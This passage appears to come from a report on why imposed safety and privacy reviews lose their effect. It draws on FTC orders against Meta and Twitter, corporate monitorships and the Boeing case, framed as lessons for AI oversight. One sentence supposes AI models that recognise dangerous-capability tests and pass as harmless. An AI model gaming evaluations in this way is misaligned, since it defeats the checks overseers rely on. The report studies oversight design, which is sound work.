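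A large technical organisation can avoid NASA's weaknesses. In the Navy's submarine safety programme, managers could not relax a requirement without approval from separate technical and verification bodies, and budget pressure had relatively little effect on safety work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also noted that the Navy had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. But the Board chose the Navy as a model because of that success, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the Navy's practices mattered.

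### Why organisations keep procedures that have no effect

Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the standard account of decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because the law, the professions and public opinion regard them as signs of a responsible organisation. The structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. But general rules often fit particular tasks badly, so an organisation would work less efficiently if it applied them strictly and would lose support if it openly rejected them. It therefore keeps the structure while its staff do the work in whatever way seems practical.

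Organisations minimise inspection or make it a formality, because close inspection would expose the gap between their formal rules and their actual work. They also measure activity instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore data on how many they cure.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be most common where outsiders struggle to judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but the quality of a school is much harder to assess. Like a school, a safety review is hard to judge, because years without an accident are only weak evidence that it works.

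A review can lose its effect in these ways without anyone being dishonest. Meyer and Rowan thought that people inside and outside an organisation mostly assume good faith, and that this assumption helps the organisation function. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), a study of 17 multinational companies based on 359 interviews, found that companies facing identical pressures decoupled policy from practice for different reasons. Where local units responded without company-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. At NASA, the board concluded that independent checks had eroded slowly and unintentionally. An enforcer who looks only for deception would miss such cases.

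A company can also follow a procedure faithfully without achieving what the procedure is for. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes this problem, called means–ends decoupling, from the classic gap between policy and practice. For example, a developer might keep its promise to test every model for dangerous biological knowledge, but the tests would no longer protect anyone if its newest models could recognise them and pass as harmless.

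An auditor can detect a gap between policy and practice by comparing the company's records with its rules. Detecting means–ends decoupling, where a company follows rules that no longer work, requires evidence about the rules' effects. Stricter rules may not prevent this kind of decoupling. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) responds to a paper by Wijen that applies the distinction to sustainability standards and describes a trade-off between compliance and achievement. An order that specifies the exact tests would make compliance easy to check but could commit the company to tests that have become useless.

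Authorities may also want less than they publicly demand. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) argues that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to treat it as a ritual. If this happens with an imposed safety review, both the company and the authority could be satisfied with a review that changes nothing.

### Courts, privacy officers and the value of vague rules

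The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when the authority checks the wrong thing. American civil rights law left employers uncertain about what they had to do, so they created anti-discrimination policies, special offices and grievance procedures. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had treated people fairly merely because such structures existed, so companies had in effect helped to define what compliance with the law meant.

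Kimberly Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that if corporate compliance programmes reduce a company's legal liability, the company has a reason to adopt one that looks convincing, whether or not it prevents misconduct. Ford and Hess summarise the result as expensive compliance structures and too little deterrence.

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to technology companies and argued that privacy policies, assessments and training records can replace real protection. *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), based on Waldman's earlier interviews with engineers and lawyers, suggested that the people designing products often understood privacy narrowly, for example as data security, and had limited contact with privacy specialists. A privacy office could therefore follow its written procedures exactly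 and still have little effect on the product.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more favourable conclusion in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders, and who said they had real influence over business strategy and product design. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this partly to the vagueness of American privacy law. The FTC could act against "unfair" or "deceptive" practices without first listing everything a company had to do, so companies needed someone senior who could anticipate its objections.

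These officers were reporting on their own influence, and the researchers had selected them for being unusually good at their jobs. Waldman heard from people closer to the products. Both accounts can be right, because an officer might shape strategy at headquarters while engineers elsewhere work as they did before.

The larger disagreement is over vague rules. Edelman argues that vague rules let companies substitute structures for results, while Bamberger and Mulligan found that they can strengthen the people inside who argue for caution. Which effect occurs probably depends on the regulator. Executives have a reason to listen to their privacy officer if the regulator is active and hard to predict, but not if it accepts a list of policies as proof of compliance. In that case, the officer could lose influence without any change in title or duties.

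### How monitors end up checking less

A monitor should be able to notice when a procedure stops influencing decisions. In 2008, Ford and Hess interviewed 20 people to find out how monitors work in practice. Almost half of them had been monitors for federal authorities. Ford and Hess concluded that monitorships usually become less ambitious than the authorities' public statements suggest, often without anyone choosing this.

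A review first loses effect in the agreement that sets out the monitor's duties. Prosecutors often want to know whether a company's culture encouraged the misconduct, but almost none of the agreements told the monitor to examine culture. The monitor at the internet company AOL nevertheless believed the job included reviewing its "compliance culture". Another monitor, whose agreement set out essentially the same duties, found it hard to know what corporate culture meant and concentrated on procedures.

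Their methods varied just as much. Some monitors interviewed only senior managers, while others made surprise visits to branch offices and spoke to ordinary staff. Senior managers can give a misleading picture. At Boeing, an expert panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. The panel also found that procedures and training changed so often that they confused employees.

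Ford and Hess use anonymous hotlines for reporting misconduct to illustrate the problem. A monitor can easily confirm that a hotline exists and that employees know about it. But few calls could mean there is little to report, or that employees fear retaliation and expect nothing to happen. One lawyer who later became a monitor took rare use of a hotline as evidence of a good culture, while the compliance consultants Ford and Hess interviewed considered it a poor indicator. If an AI safety review received no objections from staff, that would be ambiguous in the same way.

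The company, prosecutors and monitor also have incentives that can lead them to settle for a check that the required policies exist. The company wants an inquiry just rigorous enough to satisfy the government, prosecutors want to close the file without imposing unreasonable costs, and the monitor wants to deliver a credible report.

Monitorships also tended to end on the planned date, whatever the monitor had found. At Bristol-Myers Squibb, the monitor's term ended in June 2007 with a report praising the company's "outstanding global compliance program". That September, the company agreed to pay more than $515 million over illegal drug marketing and pricing, some of which took place during the monitor's term. The original case concerned securities fraud, so the monitor may have improved the company's accounting and missed the misconduct in sales. Even so, prosecutors relied partly on the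 monitor's account of improvements when they agreed to the new settlement.

After a monitor leaves, prosecutors have no department that checks on the company. Some civil regulators do better by giving the monitor's reports to their own inspectors, who use them to plan later examinations. Ford and Hess found no systematic effort by the government to learn which monitorships had worked.

They interviewed no officials from monitored companies and saw almost no monitors' reports, so they can't say how often these problems occur. They also found that a monitor can help people who already want reform. One compliance officer put recommendations into the monitor's report so that management and the board would have to accept them. That support ends when the monitor leaves, which would fit the temporary fall in violations that Gallo and colleagues measured.

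### Failure points and the signs they leave

The cases above suggest seven places to look when judging an imposed review. Each sign in the table can have a harmless explanation. For instance, reviews may get shorter because the tests have become faster. A sign is a reason to examine particular decisions, and several signs together are harder to explain as harmless.

Two of the failure points come up again later. Replacement of reviewers appears in the discussion of Meta's automation of its reviews, and scope appears in a comparison of OpenAI's two frameworks.

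| Failure point | What goes wrong | Sign it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Launches or risks fall outside the definition that triggers a review | Releases increase but reviews don't, or more launches carry labels such as "update" or "preview" |
| Timing | Reviewers see the product after the company has committed to a launch date | Assessments bear dates just before launch, or after the public announcement |
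| Information | Reviewers depend on summaries from the team that wants to launch | Reports repeat old wording and omit raw results, and exceptions stay open for years |
| Staff | Reviewers lack the time, expertise or independent funding to challenge the product team | Each reviewer handles more cases, or one person both does the work and assesses it |
| Authority | Objections don't reach the person who decides, or that person can ignore them | The record contains objections without answers, and no launch changes over a long period |
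| Replacement of reviewers | Newcomers, contractors or automated checks take over from experienced staff | Approvals become faster and objections rarer soon after the change |
| Loss of the enforcer | Officials who understood the order leave, or stop reading the reports closely | Reports draw no questions, and late or incomplete ones have no consequences |

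## What happened to the reviews imposed on Facebook and Twitter

Facebook (now Meta) has been under an FTC order since 2012 and Twitter (now X) since 2011, and both are now part of companies that build AI. The orders concern privacy and data security, but they came to require a review of new products, much as an order on AI safety would. The two cases also make a useful comparison because Mark Zuckerberg has run Facebook throughout, while Twitter got a new owner five months after its second order.

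### Facebook's first order and Cambridge Analytica

In its first complaint against Facebook, the FTC alleged that outside app developers received users' information even when users had limited who could see it. Facebook settled, and according to the FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause*, the resulting 2012 order required the company to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have outsiders assess it. The accounting firm PwC assessed the programme every two years.

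In 2014 an app called "thisisyourdigitallife" collected data on millions of Facebook users, which the site's rules still allowed. The developer sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and Facebook discovered the sale in late 2015, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). PwC's next assessment, which covered the two years to February 2017, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018), an advocacy group that had obtained a redacted copy of the assessment, pointed out that Cambridge Analytica already had the data of 87 million people.

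The data collection fell within one assessment period, and Facebook discovered the sale during the next, so PwC had two opportunities to notice the problem. 9to5Mac noted that it was unclear whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, or was required to.

PwC could also have done everything expected of it and still missed the danger. Facebook's privacy programme consists of nine "assertions" supported by 61 controls, according to a reply to the FTC that EPIC obtained. In this kind of assessment, the company states what its programme achieves, and the outside assessor tests whether the controls behind each statement work. If the company's own rules let apps collect data about millions of people, every control can work as described while that data leaves the company, which is a case of means–ends decoupling.

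In emails released to EPIC, FTC staff also complained that PwC's 2015 report did not show how Facebook had dealt with the effect of its acquisitions on privacy. This was a large omission, since Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Staff raised similar concerns about the 2017 report. The reply was that an acquired company's technology came under the privacy programme once Facebook integrated it into its own products, which left unclear what happened before then.

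The FTC was reading the reports and asking sensible questions, but one of those questions came up again two years later. The FTC did not announce that it was reopening its investigation until March 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal became public.

### The stricter order of 2020

In 2019 the Department of Justice, acting for the FTC, alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order. It alleged that the company had misled users about how much control they had over their data and what outside developers could see, and had failed to run a privacy programme that reasonably addressed the risks. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, and a new order took effect in April 2020.

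The new order is much more specific about the review. Facebook must conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and must document how it decided to deal with the risks. It must also assess privacy risks across the whole company every year, and it must report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users.

The order still lets Facebook choose its outside assessor, but the government must now approve the choice. When the FTC announced the settlement in July 2019, it said the assessor must rely on independent fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not primarily on management's assertions.

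The same announcement described a new privacy committee on Facebook's board, made up of independent directors whom Zuckerberg cannot remove alone. Zuckerberg must also personally certify that the company is complying, and a false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties.

These changes address the scope of the review, the information it relies on and the seniority of the people responsible. But the order gave the assessor no power to stop a launch. Facebook had to review each product and record its reasoning, but it still decided whether to proceed.

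### The assessor's findings and the proposed bar on launches

Facebook and the government agreed on Protiviti, a consulting firm, as the assessor. Protiviti's first report, from July 2021, covered the programme's first six months. It found that the "key foundational elements" of an effective programme were in place, but that its gaps and weaknesses required "substantial additional work" and more investment.

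The FTC based much of its 2023 order to show cause on this report. An order to show cause is a formal notice that the agency intends to change an existing order unless the company persuades it not to. The notice has headings for the areas in which Protiviti found problems, including risk assessment, incident management, data deletion, staff training and the privacy review itself. Under most of the headings, the FTC blacked out what the problems were.

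One sentence that the FTC left unredacted describes the problems with outside developers as particularly significant because they involve the same areas that led to the agency's previous action. So a year after the stricter order took effect, the assessor was still finding weaknesses in the part of the business behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

The document cites more than a thousand numbered paragraphs of findings about the gaps, but it is hard to tell from the number how serious the gaps are. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted on its blog, WSGR Data Advisor, that the FTC had not published those findings and that it was therefore unclear what the assessor had identified.

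The report also can't show that the review had weakened over time, because it was the first measurement of a new programme. It does show that an outside examiner can report unwelcome findings to the enforcer within months, which PwC apparently did not do about Cambridge Analytica in its assessments under the earlier order.

#### Two coding errors

The FTC also accused Meta of misleading users about two features. In April 2018 the company announced that apps would lose access to a user's data if the user had not opened them for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving data until June 2020. In Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13, parents were supposed to approve every contact, but between June 2018 and July 2019 coding errors let some children join group chats or video calls with people their parents had not approved.

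In one case, Messenger Kids failed to check whether the people a child added to a group were approved to talk to each other. A reviewer reading a description of the app would have seen a sensible rule about parental approval. To find the error, someone would have had to test the app with several contacts at once.

Neither problem is strong evidence against the 2020 order. The Messenger Kids errors ended before the order took effect, and the sharing with inactive apps continued for only about two months afterwards. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya questioned the connection between the alleged misrepresentations about Messenger Kids and the proposed restrictions. In its formal response, Meta (2024) presented both problems as errors it had disclosed itself.

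#### Turning the assessor's report into a stop authority

The FTC proposed several changes, including a ban on making money from data about users under 18. The most important for the design of reviews was a pause on launches. Meta would not be allowed to release any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps or weaknesses.

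The 2023 law firm commentary *FTC attempts end run to ban Meta from monetizing minors' data* objected that this would make the assessor, in its words, the master of all new launches on Facebook. That is a fair description, but the assessor would have judged the whole programme, not the product being launched. A gap in staff training could have held up an unrelated feature, or even an update that improved privacy. Meta would have had a very strong reason to close every gap quickly, but an equally strong reason to press the assessor not to find any, or to call them immaterial.

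Meta responded that the FTC was treating gaps in the programme as proof that it was ineffective, when a good assessment of any large programme will find things to improve. Meta also argued that the FTC's use of the report would impair its future efforts, and that the agency had acted just before it could review the first full assessment. American Action Forum, a think tank, similarly objected that Meta had anticipated the gaps and had plans to fix them.

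The concern about future reports is reasonable, because if a frank report leads to a ban on launches, the next assessor has a reason to write a vaguer one. But there is little point in commissioning a report if its criticisms have no consequences. A smaller consequence, such as a deadline for fixing each gap and a pause only for the products it affects, would have given assessors less reason to be vague while still making the company respond to the findings.

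### The dispute over who controls the order

The proposal led to a legal dispute that was still going on more than three years later. Meta argued before Timothy Kelly, the federal judge in Washington who had approved the settlement in 2020, that only the court could change it. The settlement has two parts, a court judgment and an FTC order attached to it as an exhibit. In November 2023 Kelly ruled that he did not retain jurisdiction over the attached order, according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*.

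Meta filed a separate lawsuit arguing that the FTC's proceedings were unconstitutional. In March 2024 another judge, Randolph Moss, declined to halt the proceedings while that case continued. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Moss called Meta's claim of irreparable harm "exceedingly weak".

The FTC had meanwhile ruled, subject to Meta's appeal, that it had the power to modify consent orders (FTC, 2024). At a hearing before the commissioners that November, Meta's lawyer pointed out that the company had expressly agreed to future modification in the 2012 order. The 2020 order had no such clause, and the lawyer argued that the omission must have been intentional (FTC hearing transcript).

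On 16 May 2025 a federal appeals court agreed with Meta that the trial court had retained authority over enforcement of the settlement, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2025). The case went back to Kelly, who had to consider whether the FTC could change the order without the court. Meta renewed its request to block the agency. In April 2026 the government replied that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026).

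In November 2026 Meta's lawyer told a judge in Washington that the court had exclusive jurisdiction over the company's settlement with the FTC, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. No ruling had emerged by early December.

Protiviti delivered its report in July 2021, and the FTC proposed its changes in May 2023. By November 2026, more than five years after the report, the parties were still arguing about who had the authority to decide on those changes. The 2020 order remained in force, so Meta still had to conduct its reviews. But the FTC had not managed to strengthen them, and Meta was free to redesign them.

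### Meta automates its reviews

The NPR report *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. These assessments cover privacy, harm to minors, and the spread of false or violent content. Until then, human reviewers had done almost all of them.

Under the old system, a product team could not release an update to billions of users until the risk assessors approved it. In the new one, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. Before launching, the team checks for itself that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or those on which the team wants more feedback, but human review is no longer the default.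 According to the documents, the product team decides whether to ask for it.

Meta says it uses automation to apply existing rules to low-risk changes, leaves new or complex questions to human experts, and audits the automated decisions. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the aim was to simplify decisions and empower product teams. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy employee who now runs a consultancy, told Allyn and Bond that automation could reduce duplicated work, as long as people check the system.

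There is a reasonable case for this, because reviewers who see thousands of minor changes may stop reading them carefully, and a rule built into software applies even when everyone is busy. Contractors' hiring tests may have had lasting effects for a similar reason.

The critics worry mostly about what counts as low risk and who decides. The documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't primarily judge them on privacy. Meta does judge them on how quickly they launch products. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

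Suppose Meta makes 10,000 changes to its products in a year and automates the review of 9,000 of them. If 1 in 100 of the automated reviews involves a change that is riskier than the questionnaire suggests, 90 such changes will launch without a person reviewing them. That could still be fewer than human reviewers used to miss, but nobody outside Meta has the figures to compare.

In October 2025 Meta also cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 of them according to the New York Times. Protti told staff in a memo that the company needed fewer people in some roles because it had replaced many individual manual reviews with a more consistent automated process.

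The cuts make it harder to rely on Meta's assurance that experts will handle the difficult cases. Someone also has to update the rules as products change, and people who review real products are the most likely to notice that a rule no longer fits. An automated review can therefore work well in its first year and gradually become less useful, even though the number of completed reviews stays the same.

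None of this necessarily violates the 2020 order. The FTC's summary says that Meta must review every new or modified product and document its decisions, but does not mention a requirement that a person conduct the review. A questionnaire that returns an instant decision might therefore satisfy the order, and it would also produce very complete records.

The change removes a check that the old procedure seems to have included, because now the team that wants to launch often confirms for itself that it may. The change came five years after the stricter order, which then had 15 years left and still required outside assessments. In the criminal cases, violations rose again after the monitor left, but if Meta's review has weakened, it weakened while an outside assessor was still supposed to be examining it.

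An internal announcement said that decisions about products and data in the European Union would remain with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, and Allyn and Bond suggest that European users could be somewhat insulated from the changes. If so, Meta is keeping a stronger procedure where it faces a different regulator, which would suggest that the law still influences how it designs its reviews.

### Attaullah Baig's suit over WhatsApp

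Attaullah Baig became head of security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, in 2021. In a lawsuit filed in September 2025, he alleged that 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers took over about 100,000 accounts a day. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* reports that Baig claimed he discovered these failures soon after arriving and saw them as violations of the FTC order. He says he warned Meta and that it retaliated, including by dismissing him. Meta disputes this and said he left because of poor performance.

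No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, then more than a year after the 2020 order took effect, a large part of Meta lacked basic control over who could see user data. That would fit the FTC's earlier concern about acquired companies.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's suit, with permission to refile. Baig had sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report certain kinds of fraud and violations of securities rules. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), Beeler found that the complaint did not sufficiently allege that Baig had reported violations of that kind. The Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) describes the underlying complaint as being about possible violations of an FTC order.

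The decision is therefore weak evidence about WhatsApp's security, but it suggests that an employee who reports a breach of an imposed review may have to present it as a securities violation to get protection under this law. By late October 2026 Baig had filed a fourth version of the complaint. Meta was asking the court to dismiss it permanently, arguing that the complaint still did not show the managers responsible knew about the reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.

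State authorities have had more success challenging Meta's public statements. A New Mexico jury found that the company had wilfully lied on 26 occasions, as Law360 reported in *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Some of the lies were about data privacy, and others were about the investigation of outside app developers that Facebook announced after Cambridge Analytica. A judge then ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. That is five times the FTC's penalty. It came on top of an August 2026 child safety settlement with nearly all the states, worth up to about $17 billion according to *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026).

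The verdict partly concerned an investigation that Meta had presented as part of the solution. That is a good reason to want evidence beyond Meta's own description of its automated reviews, even though the verdict did not address the quality of the company's product reviews.

### Twitter's two orders and Peiter Zatko's disclosures

The FTC's first order against Twitter, issued in 2011, followed two security breaches in 2009. Intruders gained administrative control of the service, and some sent messages from other people's accounts, including Barack Obama's. The FTC alleged that almost all of Twitter's employees had administrative access at the time. The order required an information security programme and an outside assessment every two years for ten years.

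In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million over a violation of that order. The government alleged that between 2013 and 2019 the company asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then also used them to target advertising. The practice continued for six years while outsiders were assessing Twitter's security programme. An assessor checking for intruders could easily have missed it, because the company itself was misusing the data.

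The 2022 order broadened the programme to include privacy. It required Twitter to examine the privacy and security risks of new products, limit employees' access to personal data, and continue to pay for outside assessments.

Two months later, Peiter Zatko sent a complaint to the FTC and other authorities, and it became public in August. Zatko, a well-known security expert, had been Twitter's head of security from November 2020 until Twitter fired him in January 2022. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order, that about half of its employees had access to sensitive live systems, and that about half of its servers ran outdated software.

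Twitter replied that it had dismissed Zatko for ineffective leadership and poor performance, and that his account contained inaccuracies and lacked context. Zatko had an obvious grievance, but he had also been unusually well placed to know whether his allegations were true. His allegation about access resembles the problem that led to the first order more than a decade earlier.

Zatko told a Senate committee in September 2022 that the FTC was not equipped for the job and let companies evaluate themselves. In Zatko's experience, Twitter's managers worried more about the French data protection authority than about the FTC. A company can treat a single fine as a cost of doing business, and apparently no one at Twitter feared that the FTC's questions would lead to a change in the business itself.

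### Twitter after the takeover

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and dismissed about half of its staff within roughly a week. On 10 November the heads of information security, privacy and compliance resigned. The same day, The Verge published an internal message in which a Twitter lawyer warned colleagues that engineers would have to "self-certify" that their work complied with the FTC's requirements. Musk told employees that the company would do whatever was necessary to follow the FTC's order.

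The government's later account comes mainly from a September 2023 court filing, for which the FTC questioned several former managers under oath. According to the filing, the cuts and resignations left more than a third of the controls in Twitter's privacy programme with no one responsible for them. Twitter also launched a new version of its paid subscription, Twitter Blue, so quickly that staff did not follow the company's usual security and privacy review process.

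The filing is an argument by one side in a lawsuit, and some of the witnesses had left on bad terms. Still, people with direct knowledge testified under oath that there were too few reviewers with too little time, while the new owner wanted the product immediately. The procedure changed over several years at Facebook and in about two weeks at Twitter.

#### X's challenge

Musk renamed the company X, and in July 2023 it asked the federal court in California to end or modify the 2022 order and to block the FTC from questioning Musk. X argued that the agency had become biased and was harassing it. A Republican-led House committee had already made a similar accusation, counting more than 350 FTC demands for information in the first months after Musk's takeover.

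X also accused the FTC of trying to influence Ernst & Young, the firm due to carry out the outside assessment. A partner at the firm had testified to feeling pressure from the agency about what the assessment should find. The government denied any improper influence and said it had asked questions because of the departures and the rushed launches.

In November 2023 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson rejected X's requests, reasoning that the 2022 order was the FTC's own and that the court had no power to rewrite it. Kelly reached much the same conclusion about Meta's order later that month, but the appeals court in Washington overturned that ruling in 2025. The appeals court's decision doesn't bind courts in California, but it gives other companies with two-part settlements an argument for taking their disputes with the FTC to a judge.

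#### The employees who limited access

In December 2022 Musk invited several outside journalists to examine Twitter's internal records, for what became known as the Twitter Files. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote in a February 2024 letter to Congress that Musk had directed staff to give one of them full access to Twitter's systems. Employees first prepared a company laptop and an account with "elevated privileges", which would have allowed more access than an ordinary employee had.

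Long-serving members of the security team then intervened because they feared that giving the outsiders direct access to the systems, as Musk had instructed, would expose private user data and violate the order. Twitter employees searched the systems for the outsiders instead. Khan concluded that the staff had been right to worry and that carrying out Musk's instruction would have violated the order.

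Khan's agency enforced the order, and she gave this account to a committee that was criticising the agency, so she had a reason to emphasise the danger. But her account describes a specific decision and its outcome, which is rare in the public record of either company. The order still changed what Twitter did after the company's owner had lost interest in the order and most of the senior people responsible for it had left.

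The employees could resist because they knew what the order said, controlled access to the systems, and could point to a legal risk in disagreements with their employer. None of these conditions is permanent. Each round of redundancies can shrink such a team, and newcomers may know the order only from reading it. An order can make such resistance more likely by naming the decisions that need a security officer's approval, so that staff don't have to rely on memory or unusual courage.

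The 2022 order will expire in 2042 unless the FTC or a court ends it earlier. In March 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, acquired X. xAI's chatbot, Grok, is available inside X, so new features that use X users' private data seem to need the review the order requires. By then the FTC was in a more awkward position to enforce the order, because Musk was working for the Trump administration and the president had just chosen a new FTC chair.

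### What lasted at each company

| | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | In force since 2012 and stricter since 2020, although the parties dispute who can change it | In force since 2011 and broader since 2022; it survived a new owner and a court challenge |
| Procedure | Reviews continue, but Meta set out to automate most of them in 2025 | Many controls lost their owners in late 2022, and at least one major launch bypassed the usual process |
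| Effect on decisions | Until 2025 reviewers could hold back an update; how often they did is unknown | Security staff prevented one instance of direct access in late 2022; evidence about ordinary launches is scarce |

The legal duty was the most durable part in both cases, largely because managers could ignore or reinterpret the order but could not end it themselves. The procedures were much easier to change. Both companies gave product teams a larger role in confirming their own compliance, Meta through a planned reform and Twitter during mass redundancies.

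Outsiders can see little of how the reviews affected decisions. The FTC's 2023 document shows that Protiviti found weaknesses in Meta's privacy review, but not whether reviewers forgot to complete forms or let dangerous products through. It also doesn't give the number of launches that reviewers delayed or changed. Without that number from before 2025, outsiders can't measure how automation affected the review.

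Even groups that took firm positions on the FTC's proposal admitted this problem. They were judging the review from a document whose most important pages they could not read. A coalition of advocacy groups, in a letter published by EPIC, called the 2020 order ineffective but acknowledged that it did not know the full extent of the violations. American Action Forum thought the FTC had overreached but accepted that the redacted passages might contain a compelling argument.

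## Choosing who enforces the duty, what a breach costs and when it ends

Managers at Facebook and Twitter could not end the FTC's orders on their own, but an enforcer can often end a company's duties or stop insisting on them. So anyone drafting an imposed review has to decide who may enforce it, what the company loses by neglecting it, and what has to happen before it ends.

### How prosecutors dropped the case against Boeing

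Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about changes to a flight-control system. The department filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day, according to the federal appeals court decision *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Boeing admitted responsibility and promised to improve its compliance programme, but the agreement did not require an independent monitor.

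In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement. *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the Department of Justice's public timeline of the case, describes the breach as a failure to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud. By the department's account, Boeing had failed for more than three years to keep one of its central promises.

Boeing next agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024 because of its provisions for choosing the monitor, including the role of diversity policy. He had no power to write a better deal himself, and Fortune (2025) reported that the resulting delay worked in Boeing's favour. The two sides renegotiated for six months, during which Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In May 2025 they signed a non-prosecution agreement that required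 Boeing to hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor. Boeing would also pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures.

O'Connor criticised this in a ruling quoted by The Spokesman-Review. He recalled that Boeing had failed to reform on its own under the first agreement, and that the government had thought this justified a monitor. Now the government proposed to let Boeing use "a consultant of its own choosing". He still dismissed the charge in November 2025, since a court cannot block a dismissal just because it disagrees with prosecutors about the public interest.

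The victims' families appealed. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal, and that victims have a right to confer with prosecutors but no general right to appeal when prosecutors drop a case. The court declined to rehear the case that May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement. But the department that decides whether Boeing has broken it declared a breach of the earlier agreement and then, just over a year later, agreed not to prosecute. Nobody can say whether a monitor would have made Boeing more honest with its regulator. The case shows more clearly that when only one prosecutor can enforce a duty, a change of policy at the prosecutor's office can end it, and the judge and the people harmed can do little about that.

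### The 2025 policy on monitors

The department also changed its general policy in May 2025. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, told prosecutors to weigh the benefits of a monitor against the expense and the interference with the company's business. If they impose one, they must cap the monitor's hourly rates, approve a budget, and meet with the monitor and the company together at least twice a year.

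A monitor's firm charged the medical device maker Zimmer between $28 million and $52 million in total, and each payment request had a single line for services rendered, according to *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships*, by Todd Haugh and Hui Chen on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A budget agreed in advance would have helped.

Other parts of the policy make monitors less likely. Under the memorandum, a company needs no monitor if its main regulator can oversee it well enough. The memorandum also relies on senior executives, who must certify at the end of an agreement, under penalty of law, that the company has an effective compliance programme. Galeotti calls these certifications "powerful incentives". They may be, but an executive can honestly certify a programme that looks sound on paper and changes few decisions.

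The decline in monitorships began before the policy. The department's Fraud Section imposed five in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025, according to a commentary on Mondaq. In 2023 the department was still reaffirming its commitment to using monitors. A designer who relied on that commitment would have expected more monitors than the Fraud Section imposed.

By March 2025 the monitorship at the commodities company Glencore had ended early, and another law firm commentary on Mondaq reported that the department was reviewing whether all the remaining monitorships were still necessary. A company whose monitorship is under review has a reason to put off expensive reforms until it knows the result.

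### Minneapolis and the case for a second enforcer

Minneapolis came close to having two enforcers for the same reforms. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, state and federal investigators each concluded that the city's police department had discriminated unlawfully. The city reached an agreement with the Minnesota Department of Human Rights in March 2023, and a state court approved it that July. The city then negotiated a separate consent decree with the federal Department of Justice, hurrying to finish before Trump's inauguration.

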